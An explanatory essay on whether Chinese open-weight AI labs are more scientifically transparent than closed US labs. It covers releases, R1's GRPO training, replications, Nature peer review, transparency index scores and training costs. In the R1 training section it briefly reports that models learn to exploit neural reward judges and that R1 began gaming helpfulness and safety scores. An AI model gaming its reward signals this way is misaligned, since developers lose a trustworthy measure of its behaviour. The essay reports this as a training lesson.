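# Are Chinese open-weight labs more scientifically transparent than closed US frontier labs?

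## What each side releases, and why

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell online access to their strongest AI models but keep the models themselves and most details of how they made them private. Several Chinese developers let anyone download their models and usually publish a paper on how they trained them. The best known are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and the Qwen team at the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are two of the larger start-ups. The contrast drew wide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the release caused the chipmaker Nvidia's shares to fall, resulting in the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on the US stock market.

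Whether this makes the Chinese labs more scientifically transparent depends on which kinds of disclosure count. To check or extend someone else's model, a scientist may need the finished model, a description of the method, the data and cost behind it, or safety test results. A developer can release any of these without the others.

### Weights, papers and data

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. Anyone who has the final weights and enough hardware can run the model, examine its internals, retrain it for a new purpose or stop it from refusing requests. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds. Some developers also release the base model, which is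 the model after its initial general training but before it is tuned for a purpose. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2 in July 2025, which lets researchers compare the model before and after tuning.

The leading US labs publish long system cards, which cover a model's risks, the safety tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added, but they say little about how they built the model. Chinese labs tend to say less about safety and more about construction, which they describe in technical reports that also give the model's test scores. Meinhardt and colleagues compared four Chinese model families of 2025 (Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5) and found that all four came with weights, architecture and code. Each had a technical report within three weeks of launch, and DeepSeek's appeared after two days.

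Many people call open-weight models "open source", which is a stricter term. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. That detail includes where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, and where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale. The developer does not have to release the data. Some open-source advocates thought this too lenient.

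Even so, almost no prominent model passes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe OSI asks for. The report is a little confusing here because it prints OSI's ten criteria for software beside the result. Those criteria do not mention training data; the data requirement comes from OSI's newer AI definition. The requirement can be met. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points to a Swiss public consortium that released its national model with weights, data and training code. In the United States, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle non-profit, does the same with its OLMo models and adds snapshots of the weights from partway through training.

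| | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | The four Chinese families (2025) | OLMo (Ai2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Size and architecture | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training method | A few sentences | In outline | Technical report | Report and full training code |
| Training data | One sentence | General description | General description | The data themselves |

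On OSI's test, a typical Chinese release ranks well above GPT-4 and well below OLMo. The most transparent developer in the table, Ai2, is American, but it is a research institute working some way behind the frontier.

### How the US labs closed

OpenAI disclosed less about its GPT models with each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In 2019 it released the full weights of GPT-2, after holding back the largest version for nine months over fears of misuse. In 2020 it kept GPT-3's weights private but published the model's size (175 billion parameters), its mixture of datasets and the computing power used to train it. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, which is about a hundred pages long and consists mostly of test results and a system card, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It cited "the competitive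 landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong," in an interview with The Verge that month.

Competition and safety do not justify the same omissions. Safety is a serious argument against releasing weights, because nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can train its safeguards away. It is a weaker argument for hiding how many chips a lab used in training and for how long. OpenAI could reply that any detail helps less careful developers catch up, but safety would then be almost impossible to tell apart from commercial advantage. Luong (2026) offers a plainer explanation in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. A lab whose edge lies in its training know-how, infrastructure and data mix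 has strong reasons to treat all of them as trade secrets, and keeping the weights private helps protect them.

Eleven days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. It released the weights of the two models under a permissive licence but did not publish base models. Meinhardt and colleagues noted that 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the larger gpt-oss model by December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on answers, and that OpenAI's closed models also ranked well above gpt-oss. Google's open Gemma models likewise rank below its closed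 Gemini models.

Meta had been the main American exception, and many Chinese labs first built on its Llama models. In a July 2024 letter defending open release, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could afford it because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, citing new safety concerns. Luong cites reports from later in 2025 that Meta might keep its next flagship model, code-named Avocado, proprietary. But Krikorian wrote in September 2026 that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks after Mozilla's first draft.

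Meta, a US company, opened its models when it had little to lose by doing so, and became warier of openness as it invested more in competing at the frontier. Its case is a reason not to attribute labs' release decisions to national character.

### The reasons Chinese developers give

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave the fullest explanation in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, six months before the company became widely known outside the field. He argued that in a fast-moving technology a closed model gives only a temporary lead, as OpenAI's experience showed, and that the lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. In his view, DeepSeek therefore loses little by publishing, and it benefits because engineers take pride in having others follow their work and a company that gives things away attracts good people. He called open source more a cultural act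 than a commercial one, and said DeepSeek would not go closed-source.

That argument is about recruitment as well as science, and Liang did not hide this. In September 2026, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu made a more political version of it in a blog post, which Zhang (2026) translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu, who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, fears a future in which a few technology companies hold the best AI and everyone else gets by with weak systems. Liu wants frontier AI "supplied to everyone, in an open and cheap way", does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it, and gives this as the reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying. The post also compared Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, which Zhang rightly calls abhorrent. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. The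 post is good evidence of what one engineer believes, and the warm response on Chinese technology forums suggests that others share the sentiment, but it is a poor guide to how DeepSeek's management decides what to publish.

Alibaba's leaders give commercial reasons for releasing open models. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that open models would create more value and reach more uses than closed ones, and that Qwen should become the Android of the AI era. The comparison is apt because Google gives Android away and earns money from what runs on it. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and a firm that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Meinhardt and colleagues cite Singapore's national AI programme, which chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model, as an example of adoption that could bring Alibaba such business.

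### Science, soft power or strategy

Outside observers have interpreted Chinese labs' openness as a scientific habit, a way to win friends abroad, and a strategy for making money or creating dependence.

The evidence that Chinese labs release models out of scientific habit comes mostly from people who have visited them. White (2026), in *Eight Days in China*, describes meetings at nine AI developers in April 2026 and reports that every one treated open source as "a default, not a strategic choice". White runs AI technology at the Linux Foundation, which exists to promote open source, so both the sympathy and the access are reasons to discount this account somewhat. White also complicates the claim by reporting that the labs use open releases to recruit and build credibility, and that they debate which parts to release and when. Baidu's releases are even harder to explain by habit. Its chief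 executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of proprietary models, and the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 only after rivals' open models had succeeded. Alibaba also loosened its licences. It limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research in 2024, then released Qwen3 under a licence that allows almost any use. Competitive pressure explains much of the other labs' openness, though habit may explain DeepSeek's.

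Published accounts of training methods favour the scientific reading, because a company interested only in downloads would have little reason to write them. Customers who want to build on a model need the weights, a licence and some assurance that it works. They don't need an account of the training method, which is useful mainly to rivals and researchers. White heard every lab credit DeepSeek's published advances, in particular a method for reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries answers and the developer adjusts it towards those that earn a reward).

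The main evidence for soft power as a motive comes from official statements. Since 2023 the Chinese government has presented itself abroad as the partner that shares AI, in implied contrast to US export controls and closed models. That contrast is central to its Global AI Governance Initiative of that year and to an action plan of July 2025. President Xi Jinping repeated the message in Shanghai in July 2026, when he urged countries to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, the day before. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that open releases themselves benefit the government by putting Chinese technology into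 working software around the world, and perhaps by earning some goodwill, at a time when US companies keep even their older models closed.

Xi's statement on open source was weaker than the headlines suggested. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) found it almost the same as a line in the 2023 initiative, and had expected stronger language if the leadership were fully committed. Xi's next point was that AI must be "secure and controllable", and he closed the speech with an old saying about adapting to changed circumstances. Sheehan took this as leaving room to change course.

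The strategic explanation has a commercial and a political version. Webster gives the commercial one, in which a start-up short of chips struggles to serve millions of users while training its next model, so it lets others run the current one and gains attention, investment and staff in return. Meinhardt and colleagues call this indirect monetisation and doubt that anyone yet knows how well it pays. Luong documents the policies behind the political version. The national AI plan of 2017 promoted open-source platforms, the Five-Year Plan of 2021 continued to emphasise them, and an initiative of August 2025 made wide adoption the central aim, while local governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou invested millions. The research group Epoch AI counted a rise from 32 to 337 Chinese open models between 2022 and 2025, compared with a rise from 213 to 622 in the United States. Luong observes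 that the growth corresponds with state support, which is a correlation, and leaves open whether China chose openness or resorted to it because it lacked chips.

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in November 2026 that open-weight release is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence" and that "the monetization phase has begun". Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees relied on hearings, classified briefings, agency advisories and briefings from three US companies that use Chinese models. The committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".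 They also point to state investors who help loss-making labs keep prices low, and to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

These quotations are good evidence of what officials want from open models and how some state academics understand the approach, but weaker evidence of why the labs publish. The licence terms in particular are weaker evidence than the committees suggest, because Meta has required the largest companies to request a separate licence since Llama 2 in 2023, and nobody took that as a sign of a US government plan. Still, the Chinese government could exploit the labs' open releases even if it did not start the practice. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, called the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation chance to cultivate global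 dependency on Chinese technology, particularly while cheap, open American alternatives are lacking.

### State support came late and could go

The order of events suggests that the state did not design DeepSeek's openness. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the company succeeded with "limited — if any — direct state support". Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had made the company well known. Before that, the state had provided general support: well-trained engineers, public research money, computing infrastructure and encouragement. One policy document suggested that academic organisations count open-source contributions alongside publications when judging scholars. Z.ai, by contrast, has state entities among its investors.

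Official attention has also brought constraints. Meinhardt and colleagues cited reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives, and warned in December 2025 that continued support for open models was "by no means guaranteed". On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which showed how the government might withdraw that support. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that the draft could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size.

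The exemptions matter as much as the threshold. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover AI technology already made public through open source or academic papers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts access through an API, which lets customers pay to send requests from their software to a model on the developer's servers. If officials came to treat posting weights as an export, a Chinese lab could keep selling foreigners access to its best model but lose the freedom to let them download it, leaving them with the same kind of access that closed US labs offer. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*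 (2026), judged that the government was not cutting off the supply for now but was making clear that it could. Public comment on the draft closed on November 15.

### What motive can and cannot tell us

A lab can publish its work for strategic reasons and still contribute real science. Other labs can try a published training method and find out whether it works, whatever the publisher hoped to gain. Plenty of ordinary science comes from people who want tenure, patents or national prestige. Similarly, the US labs have commercial reasons to look responsible, but that does not make the test results in their system cards false.

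A developer's motive helps predict what it will leave out. Weights, running code and flattering benchmark scores encourage people to adopt a model. A full account of the training data does little for adoption, helps rivals and may invite copyright claims. A lab that publishes for reach, reputation and recruits would therefore release the weights, code and scores but hold back the data, which is what Mozilla found in all sixteen releases. A lab that published purely for science would act more like Ai2. What a Chinese technical report omits therefore deserves as much attention as the accuracy of what it includes.

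Chinese labs' motives for releasing weights also affect how long they will keep doing so. Schaefer notes that frontier training keeps getting more expensive, which makes closed, paid models more tempting for Chinese firms, and that stronger models are riskier to release. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a December 2026 policy under which a model that DeepSeek has approved for its own online service needs further approval before anyone can download it. Even if every Chinese lab stopped releasing weights, people who had already downloaded R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 would still have them, and the technical reports would still be there to check.

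## Training methods that others can reproduce

A training method is reproducible in the strict sense if outsiders can run the developer's code on the developer's data and get nearly the same model. Nobody can do this with R1, because DeepSeek released neither its training data nor its training code. A method is reproducible in a looser sense, common in laboratory science, if another team can follow the published description with its own materials and get a similar result. Many teams tried this with R1, so R1 is a good test of how useful a Chinese technical report is to other scientists.

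### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the base version of its V3 model using reinforcement learning alone. Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes giving the model questions with checkable answers and letting it work out how to solve them. A program compared each maths answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and final answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge these tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

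The company turned rewards into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had published in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm gives each answer an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from it:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

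Suppose the model writes four answers, and the right one earns 1 while the three wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (DeepSeek's formula has only "std", without specifying which kind of standard deviation; the sample version would give +1.5 and −0.5.) Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probability of any word, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

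If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works only on a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Its appeal is that it needs fewer computing resources. The older standard method, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, needs an additional network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

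DeepSeek also gives the training settings. At each step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. During training, its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the good ones and tuned on those along with ordinary writing tasks. A final round of reinforcement learning added neural networks to score answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek found that the model could start gaming these scores if it trained on them for longer, and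 reporting this can save another team weeks. DeepSeek therefore used the scores only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps.

These details come from an expanded version of the paper. The first teams to copy R1 had only the January 2025 version, which was 22 pages long and left out most of the settings.

### What happened when others tried it

Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, were among the quickest to reproduce the R1-Zero method. Their project, TinyZero, appeared within days of R1 and applied the method to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations and check them, and the team estimated the cost at under $30. A model one-sixth that size never got beyond guessing, which would fit if the method needs some early successes to learn from. TinyZero is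 good evidence that the core mechanism works, but Countdown is a very narrow task.

Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, started a larger project, Open-R1, in the same month. Its engineers had R1 write solutions to maths problems and published a dataset of about 220,000 of the problems. By May 2025 they had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched the one DeepSeek had made the same way. Because this was distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), it depended on having R1's weights, and it is weaker evidence of whether the reinforcement learning recipe was complete.

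*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at TikTok's owner ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, is a harder test of the recipe. The team used Qwen2.5-32B, a public base model on which DeepSeek had also tried its method. Their first GRPO run scored 30 on AIME 2024, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's version. They concluded that DeepSeek might have omitted critical details, and complained that both the R1 report and OpenAI's post on its o1 reasoning model concealed key parts of the training.

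The team then found improvements of its own:

| Change, each added to the ones above | AIME 2024 score |
| --- | --- |
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off for length | 36 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Weight every word equally, so long answers count for more | 42 |
| Skip questions where all answers are right or all are wrong | 50 |

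The final system beat DeepSeek's score in half as many training steps, and the team released its code and 17,000 problems. Two of the team's changes address problems already visible in GRPO's formula. The system skips groups whose answers all get the same score, since their advantages are zero, and it loosens the limit on each update so that unlikely words can gain probability faster. At the usual setting of 0.2, a word with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2% in one update, which discourages the model from trying anything new. DeepSeek's expanded paper gives a setting of 10 for R1's first round of reinforcement learning and calls it crucial. That setting would let the same word reach 11%. The complaint about missing details was therefore fair, though DeepSeek later supplied at least one important detail.

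DeepSeek had withheld much less than OpenAI, although the complaint treats them alike. DeepSeek had named its algorithm and reported a score for a model anyone could download, so the team could see that its own score was 17 points lower and look for the reason. OpenAI had shown that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning but had not described the algorithm, so outsiders had nothing they could run.

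Results on Qwen models need some caution. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a Qwen maths model gained about 21 points on a standard test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or OLMo models. Training probably brought out habits Qwen had already picked up, but outsiders can't check this properly without Alibaba's data. I would not dismiss the replications for this reason, but success on other model families is stronger evidence.

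### The code underneath

During its Open Source Week, the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek released much of the lower-level software behind V3 and R1. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. This saves computation because each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. But the experts sit on different chips, which can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

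Most of the released code deals with that problem. DeepEP moves tokens between chips, DualPipe schedules the work so that chips compute while data are in transit, and a load balancer copies the busiest experts onto extra chips. DeepGEMM does the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which is faster but less exact than using the usual 16-bit ones. Other releases covered the file system that feeds data to the chips and attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones.

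DeepSeek finished with an account of one day of serving its models, which took an average of about 227 machines with eight chips each. More than half of the incoming tokens repeated text it had already processed, so it could reuse stored results. It calculated a theoretical profit margin of 545%, but noted that real revenue was far lower because its website and app were free. Companies seldom publish such figures. In May 2025 the developers of SGLang, an open program for running models, tested the engineering behind them by using DeepSeek's libraries on 96 Nvidia chips, and came close to the speeds DeepSeek had reported. Few universities have 96 such chips, so this part of DeepSeek's openness mainly helps companies.

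### Peer review in Nature

DeepSeek submitted the R1 paper to the journal Nature on February 14, 2025. According to the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025), eight reviewers went through several rounds of review with the company before publication that September. Journal referees can ask for missing details, new experiments and more modest claims, and editors can reject the paper if the answers are poor, whereas a company can post its own report without going through this process.

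Peer review changed the paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, reports that DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical points, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. DeepSeek also disclosed R1's training cost for the first time and told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Nature argued in an editorial that without outside referees, developers choose the tests they grade themselves on, and that referees can restrain the hype. It cited a concern that R1 had seen test questions during training, which DeepSeek addressed by describing its precautions and adding results on tests published after the model's release.

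Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the R1 paper, called its peer review "a very welcome precedent". Tunstall could not rule out that R1 had trained on OpenAI's outputs, but thought other labs' replications showed that the training method probably works without them. Tunstall also worked on Open-R1, so knew from experience how much the first report had left out.

Another referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, praised the disclosure, telling Science News in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that "DeepSeek basically showed its hand." But Kambhampati thought it odd to conclude that the model had learned a sound process, because GRPO rewards everything in a successful answer, including dead ends and digressions. This is a good objection, and the review did not settle it. The expanded paper still presents the moment when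 R1-Zero began writing "wait" more often as a sign of self-reflection. Researchers who disagree can at least investigate for themselves, because the weights are public.

A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* was harsher. Its author explains in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* that the R1 paper's main text describes the training data in one sentence, and that the supplement gives the number of problems used but not their sources or how DeepSeek collected them. The author compares this to a chemistry paper that doesn't name its reagents. The comparison is fair for anyone trying to rebuild R1 itself, but less fair for the training method, which other teams got to work with their own data.

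### Chinese reports and US system cards

Other Chinese labs publish at a similar level, though unevenly. In its Qwen3 report of May 2025, Alibaba described four stages of tuning and the 3,995 problems it used for one of them, but did not give its learning rates. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 report gives its learning rates and compares alternative methods, finding that training on very long answers from the start worked better than lengthening them in stages. MiniMax explained in its M1 report that reinforcement learning had stalled because its training and answering software computed slightly different probabilities, and that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer fixed the problem. In *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot introduced a change to its optimizer, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the weights, and reported training on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in error.

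The US documents from the same year give far less detail about training methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card explains that the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning but does not describe the algorithm. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 names broad techniques, such as training on human feedback and on a written set of principles. Google's Gemini 2.5 report gives somewhat more detail. It identifies the model as a mixture of experts and describes how the company kept training going when chips failed, but leaves out the model's size.

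| | Size and architecture | Main training settings | Reinforcement learning algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GLM-4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax-M1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | No | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 | Type only | No | No |

The published methods also build on one another. MiniMax tested its own algorithm against GRPO and DAPO on the same Qwen base model, and matched DAPO's score in half the steps. The American researcher Keller Jordan introduced the optimizer Muon in 2024, Moonshot adapted it to large models, and DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in 2026. V4 also uses a technique for suppressing extreme values that DeepSeek credits to OpenAI, which had described it with gpt-oss. Chinese labs use the methods that US labs publish, and US labs presumably borrow from Chinese labs as often but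 don't disclose it.

### Whether the detail has lasted

DeepSeek continues to describe its architecture and general training in detail. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists the larger model's 61 layers, its 384 experts per layer, the learning rate at the start and end of training, and the schedule for lengthening the training texts. It also reports sudden jumps in error during training, which DeepSeek traced to extreme values in the expert layers that the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the weights whenever a jump occurred. DeepSeek says that it does not fully understand why this works and that it published the technique so that others could investigate.

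The V4 report gives less detail on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained one model to imitate them all. The report says only that the GRPO settings stayed close to those in DeepSeek's earlier papers. Readers can look up the earlier settings but would have to guess at the differences. The report describes the training data in general terms, much as before.

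Moonshot released much more than the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) lists a technical report, fast attention code, a library for communication between experts and tools for running AI agents at scale. *Kimi K3*, an independent inventory posted on Hugging Face, lists a 47-page report and six code repositories under permissive licences, including the system of isolated virtual machines used to train the model on its tasks. The weights have a more restrictive licence. For someone studying how to train agents, the virtual machine system may be more useful than another page of settings in the report.

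Some developers, like Ai2 with OLMo, release much more than DeepSeek or Moonshot. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which is unrelated to Moonshot's K2, describes six models of up to 375 billion parameters that are fully open at every stage from initial training to deployment. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports describe the choices that worked and a few that failed, but don't include enough for a reader to reproduce the whole training process.

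### Who builds on the models

Researchers have come to depend on open weights. *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary by 凤凰网 of Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, says that papers using only open-weight models outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one at the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences. The count covers open models from every country, but Qwen is the most common starting point for new open models. Constellation Research (2026) quotes Hugging Face's midyear figure of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories. By the autumn report, the Qwen total had passed 170,000.

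*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and had reached 1.15 billion by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, and for 69% of the new derivatives that developers posted in February 2026. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that downloads are a rough measure, because automated systems fetch the same small model repeatedly while a company may download a large one once and use it for a year.

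Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's OLMo models, had used earlier versions of these data to argue for the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. Researchers build on the best open models, so if those are Chinese, the field's habits and tools will form around Chinese work. Lambert therefore wants American labs to have enough chips to train open models near the frontier. The report makes no policy recommendations, but one of its findings suggests people would use such models. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did exceptionally well after adjustment for size and time since release, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 underperformed.

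A model's popularity is a poor measure of its lab's transparency, though. People download Qwen far more than DeepSeek's models, even though Alibaba disclosed fewer training settings for Qwen3 than DeepSeek did for V4. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Qwen's lead to its small models. Six of these, each with 8 billion parameters or fewer, drew about as many downloads in February 2026 as six rival organisations combined. A student can run and retrain a model of that size on one graphics card, but V4 needs a rack of servers, however well DeepSeek documents it.

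## Training data, compute and cost

A team based mainly at Stanford University compiles the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most thorough comparison of what Chinese and US developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., December 2025), is the first to cover Chinese companies. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each one's flagship model. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Thirty cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage policies and incident reports.

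The team asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The team compiled reports from public documents for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, did not reply and has no score. The index does not cover Moonshot.

| | Total (of 100) | Sources of data | Size and make-up of data | Compute | Who wrote the report |
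| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | Index team |

The five developers with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. The whole gap is due to IBM (95) and the Israeli company AI21 Labs (66). The other three open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Releasing weights directly answers only one of the 100 questions, and the accompanying files answer a couple more about the model's design. Wan and colleagues suggest that IBM and AI21 disclose more because they sell mainly to businesses, which take on a model's risks when they build on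 it.

The labs earned their points in very different categories. DeepSeek earned 11 of the 34 points for what went into its model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most 3 each. The published breakdown implies 8 to 10 for Google. DeepSeek scored much lower than Anthropic on what happens after release, with about 7 of 36 points to Anthropic's 26. A scientist studying how a model was made will care much more about the first group of questions, though a regulator might reasonably prefer the second.

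The index measures whether a company answered each question, not whether the answer is true, and it weights all questions equally. Only three questions deal with training methods and code, so the reinforcement learning settings in the R1 paper added almost nothing to DeepSeek's score. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could reveal things the index team would never have found. This put DeepSeek, Alibaba and Anthropic at a disadvantage, though Anthropic still scored higher than Google and OpenAI. The index is good evidence that open weights don't guarantee openness about everything else, but it is much weaker evidence about Chinese labs in general because it covers only two Chinese companies.

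### What $5.6 million paid for

After R1's release, many commentators wrote that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for under $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and describes V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek counted the GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour) in initial training, in training on longer texts and in final tuning, then multiplied by an assumed rental price:

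(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) GPU-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for just under two months. It owned the cluster, so the $2 is an assumed price for chip time, not a bill that anyone paid. DeepSeek also states in the report that its cost total excludes earlier research and trial runs. People who quoted the total as the cost of building the model did not make this clear.

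Outsiders can check whether the stated hours are plausible. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the 2.664 million hours of initial training, this averages about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a somewhat different formula and predicted about 2.5 million hours. Both checks suggest that the stated hours were enough for the final run, but neither measures what DeepSeek spent before it.

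DeepSeek calculated the R1 training cost it gave in Nature, $294,000, in the same way. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the index team's file on the company, sets out the parts. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours making examples for tuning, then ran 512 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for 80 hours to train R1:

5,000 + (512 × 198) + (512 × 80) ≈ 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each

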